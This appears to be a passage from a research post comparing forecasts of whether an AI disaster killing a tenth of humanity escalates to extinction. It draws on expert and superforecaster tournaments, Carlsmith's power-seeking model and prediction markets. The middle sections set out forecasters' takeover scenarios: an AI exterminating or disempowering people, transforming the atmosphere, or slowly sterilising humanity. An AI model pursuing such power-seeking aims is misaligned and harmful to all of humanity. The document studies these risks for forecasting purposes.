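| 2050 to 2100 | 25% | 27% |

The experts and superforecasters nearly agree about the second half of the century but disagree strongly about the years before it. Their different forecasts of AI progress may explain this. According to Rodriguez and Harris, the median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2046 among the experts and 2060 among the superforecasters. These dates imply that the experts expected most catastrophes in the 2040s to involve far more capable AI than the superforecasters did.

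This also limits how much agreement we can infer from the figures for 2100. The groups differ only 1.4-fold on escalation by 2100, but more than fivefold by 2050. On the chance of a catastrophe, they differ almost sixfold by 2100 and about sevenfold by 2050.

The deadline explains some of the rise, because a catastrophe that strikes shortly before it may not have time to end in extinction. Over a longer period, a smaller share of catastrophes happens that close to the deadline. If catastrophes are spread evenly within each period, extinction would have to follow the catastrophe by about 16 years for this effect alone to raise the superforecasters' figure from 4 percent for 2050 to 18 percent for 2100. That seems slow for an AI able to kill everyone.

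A long delay between catastrophe and extinction is more plausible for nuclear war, where the ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk rises ninefold between 2030 and 2100 although the weapons already exist. Famine would take years to kill most survivors, and the last few thousand could survive for decades. For causes outside human control, the ratio falls from 15 percent in 2030 to 9 percent in 2100, so a habit of giving very low extinction figures for early dates doesn't fully explain the rise.

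The survey after the tournament seems to offer a more direct test. Participants estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100 if general AI, meaning cheap systems that could fully replace human labour, arrived by 2070. The median among 78 superforecasters was 1 percent, compared with their median of 0.225 percent for extinction through AI without that assumption. The AI experts' medians were 6 and 2 percent. Hadshar reports that superforecasters more than quadruple their forecasts when they assume general AI.

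However, the conditional question asked about extinction from any cause, while the other figures cover only extinction through AI. In the main tournament, the median forecasts for extinction from any cause were also 1 percent for superforecasters and 6 percent for experts. Respondents probably had AI in mind when they answered the conditional question, but if they took it literally, the assumption of general AI may hardly have changed their forecasts.

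### Arguments about the last survivors

Teams summarised their discussions in writing, and Hadshar sorts the arguments under six headings. Some arguments concern whether advanced AI will arrive, whether researchers will align it with human goals, and whether governments will regulate it or give it control of weapons. A forecaster who doubts that dangerous AI will arrive lowers the probabilities of catastrophe and extinction by the same factor, so the escalation probability stays the same. Disagreement about whether dangerous AI will arrive could therefore explain why the groups differ much more on catastrophe by 2100 than on escalation.

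AI experts and superforecasters disagreed about how AI would affect the economy. According to Rodriguez and Harris, the experts gave a 25 percent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2 or 3 percent. One superforecaster who took part guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI came from different views of how powerful it would become this century.

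The most common argument against extinction was that killing all but 5,000 people is extremely difficult. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted peoples number about ten thousand, twice the tournament's threshold, and depend on nobody else. Hunting them down would take an AI a great deal of effort and gain it very little. Another team argued that an AI that attacked its human rivals would have no more reason to exterminate villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate raccoons, because neither could threaten it.

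Some participants expected people to fight back. An AI would have to build up mines, factories and chip supplies before it could do without humans, and the world's armed forces, including crews at sea, could attack it in the meantime. If the war went badly but humans won, the result could be a catastrophe with many survivors.

Other participants argued that an AI could kill remote people without looking for them. It might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, or turn all available matter into computing equipment. Several teams added that an advanced AI could invent weapons nobody has thought of, so today's logistical difficulties may be a poor guide to what it could do.

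The argument from remoteness is strong if the AI kills people because they are in its way or might switch it off, but it fails if the AI makes the planet uninhabitable, because people in a Saharan village also need oxygen. The escalation probability therefore depends largely on how likely a lethal AI is to transform the environment rather than just defeat its opponents. The tournament had no question about that, or about a future in which an AI leaves remote communities alive but permanently takes control of everything else. A follow-up study by the same organisers covers the second scenario.

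### The spread of individual forecasts

Outside analysts have used individual answers to the extinction questions, but calculating individual escalation probabilities would also require the same people's answers about catastrophe.

The extinction answers varied widely. Six of the seven participants who put extinction through AI at exactly zero were superforecasters, as were eight of the ten who gave zero for nuclear war. One participant later reported giving extinction through AI a 22 percent chance. Some answers were careless. Another participant recalled people who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. A few such answers barely affect a median, but anyone who calculates ratios for individual participants would have to decide whether to discard them.

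The medians are also less stable than their decimal places suggest. The superforecasters' median for extinction through AI by 2100 is 0.38 percent among all 88 and 0.225 percent among the 78 who also answered the later survey. Leaving out ten people lowers it by 40 percent. Participants probably rounded their answers, so the median can jump from one round number to the next. For example, if the two middle answers were 0.25 and 0.5 percent, the median would be 0.375 percent. The escalation probability would be 12 percent using 0.25 percent instead of 0.38, and 23 percent using 0.5 percent.

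Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower figures. Hadshar reports the medians of the top fifth of each group by reciprocal score.

| Group, AI by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction | Implied escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Top fifth of superforecasters (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% | 5% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
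| Top fifth of AI experts (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% | 8% |

Among superforecasters, the best predictors give almost the same chance of catastrophe as the rest, but less than a quarter of the chance of extinction that the rest give. The two groups therefore disagree almost entirely about how likely a catastrophe is to escalate to extinction. The five experts' forecasts also imply a much lower probability of escalation than their colleagues' forecasts do, though a result from five people could easily be chance.

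The pattern is similar for extinction from any cause. Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports a median of 0.4 percent in the top fifth of superforecasters and 7 percent in the bottom fifth. The figures are 1.1 and 32 percent for experts. Clancy reasons that people who can predict their opponents' views plausibly understand their arguments best, which would be a reason to trust the lower forecasts.

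A less flattering explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do, which misleads them most when their own view is unusual. The journal article found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts of it. Someone who gives extinction a 30 percent chance in a group whose median is 1 percent will score badly if they make this mistake, whether or not 30 percent is sensible. Hadshar adds that superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years.

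### Percentages, odds and earlier estimates

The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates online. Their median forecasts were 5 percent for extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction through AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures. In a second survey, the researchers gave people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States. Respondents then answered in the form "1 in X". The new medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction through AI, lower by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

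The second survey changed both the format and the examples, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The examples had at least some effect. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the researchers removed the lowest examples in a later test, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. These respondents may have meant only that they found extinction very unlikely.

In a comment under the announcement, an employee of the institute wrote in a personal capacity that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to thinking in probabilities. The commenter who had raised the issue agreed, but replied that a much smaller effect could still be huge. Asking for odds might lower the experts' answers ten-thousandfold and the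 superforecasters' a thousandfold, which would still fit the employee's expectation. When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the researchers had not yet tried the second format on either group.

The ratios between risk estimates changed less from the first survey to the second than the estimates themselves. Respondents rated extinction through AI 40 percent as likely as extinction from any cause in the first survey and 50 percent as likely in the second. An escalation probability, the ratio of extinction to catastrophe, might be equally stable if a new format lowered both figures by the same factor. But if people chose the lowest number offered for extinction and a moderate one for catastrophe, the ratio would fall sharply.

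Earlier estimates may also have influenced the forecasts. The background material for the AI questions listed seven forecasts and surveys, including the 2008 Oxford survey. Four gave 5 percent, and the other three gave 10 percent, 0 to 10 percent and 0.05 percent. The AI experts' first median was 6 percent, close to the most common figure, while the superforecasters started at 0.5 percent. The experts may have relied on the list, or they may already have agreed with it, since some of the estimates came from people in the same community. One participant suspected that the list held forecasts down, because people treated 10 percent as the extreme pessimists' answer and did not want to exceed it.

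Either effect would distort the escalation probability if it acted mainly on the extinction answers. An expert who adopted 5 percent for extinction but estimated the chance of a catastrophe independently could end up with almost any ratio between the two.

### Results up to 2025

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in September 2025, was the first large check on the forecasts. It covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of them were about AI benchmarks, where progress was faster than either group had expected. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

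| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, where the experts made larger errors. The experts expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

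Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, and this result supports using medians for single questions.

As Karger had expected, short-run accuracy was little help in judging whose view of long-run risk is better. People who disagreed strongly about risk in 2100 had made surprisingly similar forecasts for the next few years, so the early outcomes could hardly distinguish between them. None of the resolved questions covered how far a disaster spreads once it begins.

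The faster progress makes the superforecasters' low escalation figures for 2030 and 2050 less credible. If those figures were low because the superforecasters did not expect advanced AI until around 2060, an earlier arrival should raise them towards the 25 percent implied for the second half of the century. All the forecasts date from before the release of ChatGPT. The superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance, and the experts 9 percent, that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that general AI exists.

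## Other estimates that split an AI catastrophe into steps

Several smaller studies also divide an AI catastrophe into stages, but many of the stages are defined by financial damage or loss of control instead of deaths. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated a 40 percent chance that AI failures, if they cost over a trillion dollars, would go on to permanently disempower nearly everyone. In early 2024 seven superforecasters put the chance of extinction at about 6 percent on average if an AI disaster had already killed more than a million people and extinction-level pathogens had become feasible. The two estimates are compatible because people who have lost all power may still be alive.

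### Two levels of collapse in the 2015 report

In *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) give two probabilities for most of the dangers they cover. The first is the chance of reaching the "infinite threshold", an impact large enough to start a chain of events that could lead to the collapse of civilisation and then to something worse. The second is the chance of an "infinite impact", in which everyone dies or civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. They define collapse as a drastic, worldwide and lasting fall in population and social complexity, but don't specify a death toll.

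Pamlin, of the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm, and Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute, compiled the report from existing estimates rather than a questionnaire, and called the results placeholders. Most cover the next 100 years. Anders Sandberg, who had helped run the 2008 Oxford survey, contributed to the report, so it is not fully independent of that survey.

For AI, the probabilities of reaching the threshold and of an infinite impact are both given as 0 to 10 percent. Because the ranges are identical, the chance that the first leads to the second could be almost anything up to 100 percent. For the other risks, no estimate of an infinite impact exceeds 0.1 percent, although some of the thresholds have a 5 percent chance of being reached.

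Pamlin and Armstrong call extremely intelligent AI a unique risk because extinction is more likely than a lesser impact, which implies an escalation probability above 50 percent. They expect such an AI to improve itself and gather resources whatever its original goals, and to build a world without humans if those goals give no weight to human survival. This argument applies only to extremely intelligent AI. They list AI-enabled warfare as a separate possibility, and a war is much more likely to leave survivors.

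### Carlsmith's chain from failure to disempowerment

Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 as the product of six probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened. He considered systems that have advanced abilities, make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
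|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
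| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In the fifth step, Carlsmith directly stated a probability of escalation. However, the lower threshold, a trillion dollars in damage, is only about 1 percent of the world's yearly output. AI systems could do that much damage without killing anyone, so the threshold is far below a catastrophe in which a tenth of humanity dies.

The upper threshold, disempowerment, isn't a death toll either. Carlsmith thought disempowerment would almost always be an existential catastrophe, but it could leave billions of people alive under the control of machines. Since extinction would also disempower everyone, Carlsmith's figures imply at most a 40 percent chance that trillion-dollar failures would escalate to extinction. If half of all disempowerments ended with everyone dead, the chance would be 20 percent.

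Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate from 5 percent to more than 10 percent, but the new total doesn't show whether the probability of the fifth step changed. Superforecasters also forecast the steps in Carlsmith's argument and arrived at a lower overall risk.

### Sceptics and concerned experts in 2023

After Karger and colleagues found that neither side in the 2022 tournament had persuaded the other, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

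In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues mainly asked sceptics and concerned participants how likely an existential catastrophe through AI was by 2100. They defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Three of the six concerned participants who became less worried attributed the change to the attention AI risk had received since GPT-4's release rather than to anything the sceptics had told them.

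Participants also gave forecasts for a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction, the loss of at least half the population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10. The table shows the medians.

| Outcome | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI unintentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | 3% |
| People use AI to cause extinction by 2100 | 0.03% | 0.5% |
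| Any of the bad outcomes before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Any of them from 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Any of them from 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of them by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The last row implies that the sceptics see a 30 percent chance of a bad outcome within a thousand years and the concerned see a 40 percent chance. Rosenberg and colleagues present this as substantial agreement. The sceptics' 30 percent is inexact, because their medians for the three periods add up to almost 40 percent.

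The agreement comes from counting more outcomes and allowing more time. The three kinds of extinction by 2100 add up to 0.06 percent for the sceptics and 15.5 percent for the concerned, about 260 times as much. For any bad outcome by 2100, the concerned group's figure is less than five times the sceptics', so counting more outcomes closed most of the gap when measured as a ratio. In percentage points, however, counting more outcomes widened the gap from 15 to 27, and it shrank to 10 only when the period grew to a thousand years. The sceptics' median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned, so a deadline of 2100 excluded most of what worried the sceptics.

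The concerned group and the sceptics differed widely on how severe a bad outcome would be. Dividing each group's extinction total by its estimate of the chance of any bad outcome before 2100 gives 44 percent for the concerned group and under 1 percent for the sceptics. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters were much closer on how likely a catastrophe was to escalate to extinction.

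The comparison exaggerates the difference, because misery counts as a bad outcome even if nobody dies. The sceptics gave a 4 percent chance to a large fall in well-being through misuse of AI, which is more than half of their 7.6 percent. Their answers therefore don't imply that a disaster that killed half of humanity would have less than a 1 percent chance of going on to kill everyone.

Another question, about the chance that AI would kill at least 60 percent of humanity within five years by 2100, comes closer to that. A sceptic whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake answered 1.5 percent, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.2 percent. These figures imply that a disaster on that scale would have about a 13 percent chance of becoming an existential catastrophe. Because both answers came from one person, the ratio avoids the problems of dividing group medians, but it is only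 one person's view. Blake also counted disasters in which terrorists used AI to design a virus, or in which AI upset the balance of power and caused a nuclear war.

### Whether a lethal AI would stop

A concerned participant called Riley thought an AI willing to kill 60 percent of humanity would very likely not care about the remaining 40 percent. It would want their energy and materials and would regard any resistance as a nuisance. Xander, also in the concerned group, argued that an AI would need the Earth's resources most at the beginning, before it expanded into space. If it could easily kill 90 percent of people, it would lose out by leaving anything valuable to the rest.

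Vincent, another concerned participant, was less definite. An early AI might destroy armies and governments so that nobody could retaliate, which would kill a great many people. The survivors' fate would then depend on the system's goals. It might use them for a while and later stop providing for them.

Blake compared the survivors to cockroaches. People kill the ones in their kitchens, but most cockroaches live nowhere near a house, and nobody has tried to hunt them all down. Another sceptic, Gus, put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15 percent and believed some other sceptics would find even that too high. Some sceptics expected war or mass death to cause a collapse, followed by a recovery after which people would either control AI or decide not to build it again.

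Blake also doubted that an immortal machine would hurry to kill everyone within a human lifetime when it could sterilise humanity slowly instead. A moderator replied that the expansion of the universe puts more resources out of reach every year, and that people who had built one powerful AI could build a rival. The sceptic Flint concluded from the point about resources that if nearly all of them lie beyond the Earth, an AI in a hurry should leave.

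A slow extinction could easily end after the 2100 deadline, which may partly explain the sceptics' low ratios.

The two groups also broke the future into steps in opposite ways. A participant called Teshi said that sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while the concerned list the things that must go right for humanity to survive. With five steps at 80 percent each, the first method gives a 33 percent chance of extinction and the second gives 67 percent. Carlsmith, who was more worried than most sceptics, also used the first method. Neither method is wrong in itself, but people using either can easily overlook routes to the other outcome.

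A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project suggested that the sceptics could rely on the historical record, since nobody has ever built a technology able to kill everyone, while the concerned needed a longer argument to explain why the future will be different. Another commenter replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade a group of skilled forecasters is a strong sign that an argument is weak. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), the journal version, presents the project as an exploration of the limits of adversarial collaboration.

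### Extinction after an earlier AI disaster

Both groups in the 2023 project also forecast how particular events before 2030 would change their estimates. One such event was two separate incidents in which AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people. The median sceptic gave this a 0.2 percent chance. If it happened, the sceptics would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 from 0.1 to 1.3 percent.

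McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed the same idea further in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their minds about the risk of extinction through AI. Like the 2022 tournament, they defined extinction as a population below 5,000. They turned the answers into 75 questions and surveyed eight superforecasters, all of whom had taken part in the 2023 project, about the most promising ones.

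One question is about an AI disaster by 2050 that kills more than a million people without any human intending it. For the answer to be yes, a panel of experts must also conclude later that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of similar events. The seven superforecasters who answered gave a yes about a 6 percent chance on average. They said a yes would multiply their estimate of the chance of extinction, which started at about 0.26 percent, by 23 on average.

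Multiplying 0.26 percent by 23 gives 6 percent, but the averages can't all describe one person. Someone who gives an event a 6 percent chance can multiply their extinction estimate by at most about 17 if it happens, because with a larger factor the risk from that event alone would exceed their original estimate of the total risk. McCaslin and colleagues attribute much of the question's high rating to one person's strong opinion. That person must have thought the disaster very unlikely but very alarming.

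A second survey, in early 2024, avoided this problem because its seven superforecasters considered complete scenarios. Each gave every scenario a probability, with the total required to be 100 percent, and estimated the probability of extinction in each one. McCaslin and colleagues then combined the answers.

| | Chance of this happening | Extinction through AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios together | 100% | 0.94% |
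| Over a million dead through AI by 2050, with an ineffective response, and experts judge by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens are feasible | 2.82% | 6.21% |

The 6.21 percent is an answer to a conditional question rather than a ratio of two published medians. Multiplying the two figures in the second row gives 0.18 percent, about a fifth of the total risk. These superforecasters therefore placed the other four fifths in futures where at least one of the two warnings never comes.

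One superforecaster's estimate probably accounts for about two thirds of the 0.94 percent average. The average had been 0.25 percent in July 2023, and most of the increase came from that person, who went from 1 to 4.2 percent. Another went from 0.1 to 0.4 percent, and the other five didn't change their estimates.

These questions also differ from an ordinary escalation probability because the million-death question can resolve only if a panel of experts survives the disaster and assesses the response. A disaster that killed a million people and then everyone else within days would not count. The 6 percent is therefore mainly the chance that a later AI disaster causes extinction, after an earlier one has shown that AI can kill on a large scale and that governments are bad at preventing it. The chance that a disaster already under way would continue to extinction could be much higher, particularly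 for someone who expects a hostile AI to strike only once.

The experts were not asked the million-death question, but they did answer one about a loss of control without deaths. In one example, AI systems freeze the assets of at least 1 percent of a country's people for more than a year. In another, they stop at least 5 percent of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. On average, the experts gave an event of this kind a 37 percent chance by 2030. Such an event would raise their estimate of the chance of extinction by a factor of 1.9, from about 17 to 32 percent.

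The superforecasters' average factor was 13, but again because of one person, who gave the event a 0.5 percent chance and would raise their estimate of the extinction risk from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. On average, the other seven would hardly change their estimates. Most of these sceptics evidently did not see a bureaucratic loss of control as a step towards extinction.

Conditional forecasts are hard even for experienced forecasters. Many at first gave answers that implied extinction and the warning event were more likely to happen together than extinction was to happen at all, which is impossible. McCaslin and colleagues built a check into the survey that prompted people to correct such answers. They also warn that there is little evidence on how accurate conditional forecasts are.

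### Disasters by death toll on Manifold

Users of the prediction market Manifold bet, mostly with a play currency called mana, on questions that anyone can write. The price of a Yes share serves as the probability. In early 2025 the site had a series of questions by a user called Scrooge McDuck about increasingly severe AI disasters before 2029, and questions by other users about larger disasters.

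| Outcome | Deadline | Probability in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI disaster kills at least 1,000 people | before 2029 | 55% |
| AI disaster kills at least 10,000 people | before 2029 | 56% |
| AI disaster kills at least 1 million or does $100 billion of damage | before 2030 | 32% |
| AI disaster kills 1 million or does $1 trillion of damage | before 2070 | 44% |
| AI wipes out humanity, in Eliezer Yudkowsky's question | before 2030 | 13% |
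| AI wipes out humanity, in Martin Randall's question | before 2030 | 5% |
| AI wipes out humanity | before 2100 | 12–13% |

The first two rows contradict each other, since dividing one by the other gives an escalation probability of 102 percent. This is probably due to a lack of interest, as each question had fewer than 15 traders.

On a busy market, someone would have corrected the error for profit. A trader could buy a Yes share in the 1,000-death question for 55 mana and a No share in the 10,000-death question for 44. At least one of the two would pay 100 mana whatever happened, so the trader would gain at least 1 mana on the 99 spent. But few people would bother, because the mana would be tied up until 2029 and buying more than a few shares would move the prices and remove the gain.

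The questions about larger disasters are hard to compare with the ladder. Scrooge McDuck's questions require the AI to act maliciously, recklessly or with poor judgement, and exclude cases where it follows an authorised person's orders. The question about a million deaths or $100 billion of damage includes deliberate misuse by people, and the financial threshold makes it much easier to satisfy. Technology companies lost about $1 trillion in market value in early 2025 when an AI model from the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention, although these questions were presumably meant to cover more direct harm.

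The escalation probability from a million deaths or $100 billion of damage to extinction before 2030 is 41 percent using Yudkowsky's question and 16 percent using Randall's. Traders on Yudkowsky's question may have been more worried about AI already, since he is well known for expecting AI to kill everyone. The two questions also reward traders differently. A question that resolves only once the outcome is known favours No, for the same reason that Metaculus points may favour low forecasts of extinction. Yudkowsky's question instead cancels in 2027, and traders keep any profits from changes in the price. They are therefore betting on what other traders will think, so a price of 13 percent needn't mean that anyone thinks the chance of extinction is 13 percent.

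The price for extinction before 2100 was no higher than for Yudkowsky's 2030 deadline, probably because different people traded on the two questions and few wanted to leave their mana in a market that would stay open for 75 years. Taken literally, the two prices would mean that AI poses almost no risk of extinction after 2030.

Metaculus had two questions with lower thresholds at the same time. Forecasters gave an 80 percent chance that an AI malfunction would kill at least 100 people or do $1 billion of damage before 2032, and a 25 percent chance that one would kill at least 1,000 or do more than $200 billion of damage. The implied escalation probability is 31 percent. This result is more orderly than Manifold's, but we can learn little about extinction from it, because a badly designed medical system or a fault in self-driving cars could kill 1,000 people without endangering humanity as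 a whole.

### Estimates with only one level

Many of the best-known estimates from 2026 can't be used in the same way because they cover only one severity. Evan Hubinger, for example, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10 percent but gives no figure for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. Hubinger's escalation probability from any cause must still be above 10 percent, because the chance of the smaller disaster can't exceed 100 percent. Calculating a higher minimum would require knowing how likely Hubinger thinks the smaller disaster is. If that chance were 12 percent, the escalation probability would be above 83 percent, and if it were 40 percent, the escalation probability would be above 25 percent.

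## What the figures imply about an AI catastrophe becoming extinction

When their death-toll thresholds are aligned, the main forecasts since 2022 imply a roughly 7 to 25 percent chance that an AI disaster that has killed a tenth of humanity goes on to kill everyone. For a nuclear disaster of the same size, the range is about 0.5 to 7 percent. The AI figure probably depends most on what share of AI disasters forecasters expect to be takeovers, in which an AI system itself acts against people, rather than accidents or misuse, which usually leave survivors.

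### The estimates side by side

The last two columns of the table give the escalation probabilities. Nuclear war serves as a comparison where a source covers both causes.

| Source and date | People | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Asked directly or implied | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | conference participants, number unknown | 1 billion dead | extinction | implied | 100% | 10% |
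| Carlsmith, 2021 | one philosopher | $1 trillion of damage | nearly everyone disempowered | stated directly | 40% | – |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | 88 | 10% dead | under 5,000 left | implied | 18% | 2% |
| 2022 tournament, specialists | about 30 on AI, 13 on nuclear war | 10% dead | under 5,000 left | implied | 25% | 7% |
| Blake, a sceptic in the 2023 project | one | 60% dead | existential catastrophe | implied | 13% | – |
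| McCaslin and colleagues, early 2024 | seven superforecasters | over 1 million dead, plus two other conditions | under 5,000 left | asked directly | 6% | – |
| Metaculus, October 2024 | 226 on AI | population down 10% | population down 95% | asked directly | 68% | 5% |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | 329 on AI | population down 10% | population down 95% | asked directly | 30% | – |

Every source that covers both causes gives a higher figure for AI. That figure is about four times the other among the tournament's specialists and roughly ten or more times elsewhere.

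Nuclear war has a low escalation probability in these forecasts even though it could kill most of humanity. ÓhÉigeartaigh's (2025) research review, *Extinction of the human species*, cites a model in which a war between Russia and the United States kills over five billion people, mainly through famine, although another team predicts much less smoke and a milder outcome. ÓhÉigeartaigh still thinks such a war would be unlikely to cause extinction directly.

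Three rows are hard to compare with the rest because Carlsmith and McCaslin et al. start from much smaller disasters and Blake starts from a larger one. Some disasters that kill a tenth of humanity never go on to kill 60 percent, so Blake's escalation probability from a tenth would be at most 13 percent.

### Converting to one pair of thresholds

The Ragnarök question about AI is about the chance that an AI disaster which has killed a tenth of humanity goes on to reduce the population by 95 percent. That would leave about 400 million people, and another Metaculus question is about the chance of extinction from that point. Multiplying the two answers gives the chance that an AI disaster which has killed a tenth of humanity ends in extinction.

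| | From 10% to 95%, AI | From under 400 million to extinction, any cause | From 10% to extinction, AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 68% | 30% | 20% |
| Latest readings | 30% | 22% | 7% |

The late 2024 result is in line with the tournament's 18 to 25 percent. The latest result, which combines an answer from June 2026 with one from October 2025, is much lower, and closer to the 5 and 8 percent implied by the forecasts of the participants who, according to Hadshar, were best at predicting what others would forecast.

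The tournament counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction, while the Metaculus question requires that nobody survive. This difference probably matters little. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied whether a collapse of civilisation would cause extinction, estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not once between 80,000 and 8,000 people remain. If so, a population below 5,000 would usually die out anyway.

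The inference is weakest where it relies on the question about 400 million survivors, because that question covers all causes, and people hiding from a hostile AI might have worse prospects than survivors of a nuclear winter. We can estimate the figure for nuclear war separately. In Metaculus' *If there's a nuclear conflict involving >1,000 detonations, will humanity be extinct*, 57 forecasters put the chance of extinction within 50 years of such a war at 4 percent. On a related question, forecasters gave a 37 percent chance that fewer than 400 million people would be alive 50 years after the war. Dividing 4 by 37 implies an 11 percent chance that a population reduced that far by the war would die out.

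Since 11 percent is below the all-cause figures of 22 and 30 percent, consistent forecasters would have to give AI more than the average. In autumn 2024, AI accounted for about three quarters of the risk of near extinction on Metaculus. If the remaining quarter behaved like nuclear war, AI's own figure x would have to satisfy

0.75 × x + 0.25 × 11% = 30%,

which gives 36 percent. This raises the late 2024 result from 20 to 25 percent. The same correction raises the latest result only from 7 to 8 percent, so the mixing of causes matters less than it first seems.

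Disagreement among the forecasters matters more. In early October 2025, the middle half of Metaculus forecasts on the question about 400 million survivors ranged from 8 to 50 percent. Multiplying that range by the latest forecast of 30 percent for the first step gives a combined probability of 2 to 15 percent.

Even the fall from 20 to 7 percent is uncertain. A second estimate, which involves only AI, uses lbiii's question on whether AI will cause the population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. In early 2025 the question's median was 1 percent, and the Ragnarök answers implied a 13.2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, so the escalation probability was about 8 percent. By late October the figures were 2 and 9.5 percent, which raised the escalation probability to 21 percent. This is weak evidence of a rise, since a median of 1 or 2 percent can double when a few people revise their answers,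 but it shows that the direction of change depends on which questions one combines.

On Metaculus, 196 forecasters give a 5 percent chance that a nuclear catastrophe would go on to reduce the population by 95 percent. Multiplying that by 11 percent gives a 0.5 percent chance that such a catastrophe would end in extinction, and multiplying it by the all-cause 30 percent gives 1.5 percent.

The nuclear answers don't fit together well, though. If a war with more than 1,000 detonations had a 37 percent chance of leaving fewer than 400 million people alive, the figure for all nuclear catastrophes could be 5 percent only if at most about one in seven of them were such wars. That share is hard to believe when each catastrophe kills at least 830 million people, so either the 5 percent is too low or the 37 percent is too high.

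### A single curve of severity

Researchers often describe the sizes of wars, epidemics and other disasters with a power law, in which the chance of a disaster at least as large as x is proportional to x to the power −a. The exponent a measures how quickly large disasters become rarer. A 95 percent loss is 9.5 times as large as a 10 percent loss, so the escalation probability from one to the other is

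P(at least 95% lost | at least 10% lost) = 9.5^(−a).

Solving for a gives the exponent that each forecast would require.

| Forecast on Metaculus | Escalation from 10% to 95% | Exponent a |
|---|---|---|
| AI, October 2024 | 68% | 0.17 |
| AI, Besiroglu's table of September 2023 | 55% | 0.27 |
| AI, June 2026 | 30% | 0.53 |
| Nuclear war, community prediction | 5% | 1.3 |
| Nuclear war, Besiroglu's table of September 2023 | 2% | 1.7 |

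With an exponent of 1.7, a disaster at least twice as deadly is less than a third as likely, compared with about 83 percent as likely with an exponent of 0.27. At the lower exponent, probability falls slowly as the death toll rises.

It is hard to determine from historical data which exponent is right. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the 1918 influenza killed 1 to 5 percent of the world's population. No war or epidemic since then has killed a tenth of humanity. An exponent based on the past century's wars and epidemics therefore describes disasters below both thresholds, and applying it to larger ones assumes that the same curve continues.

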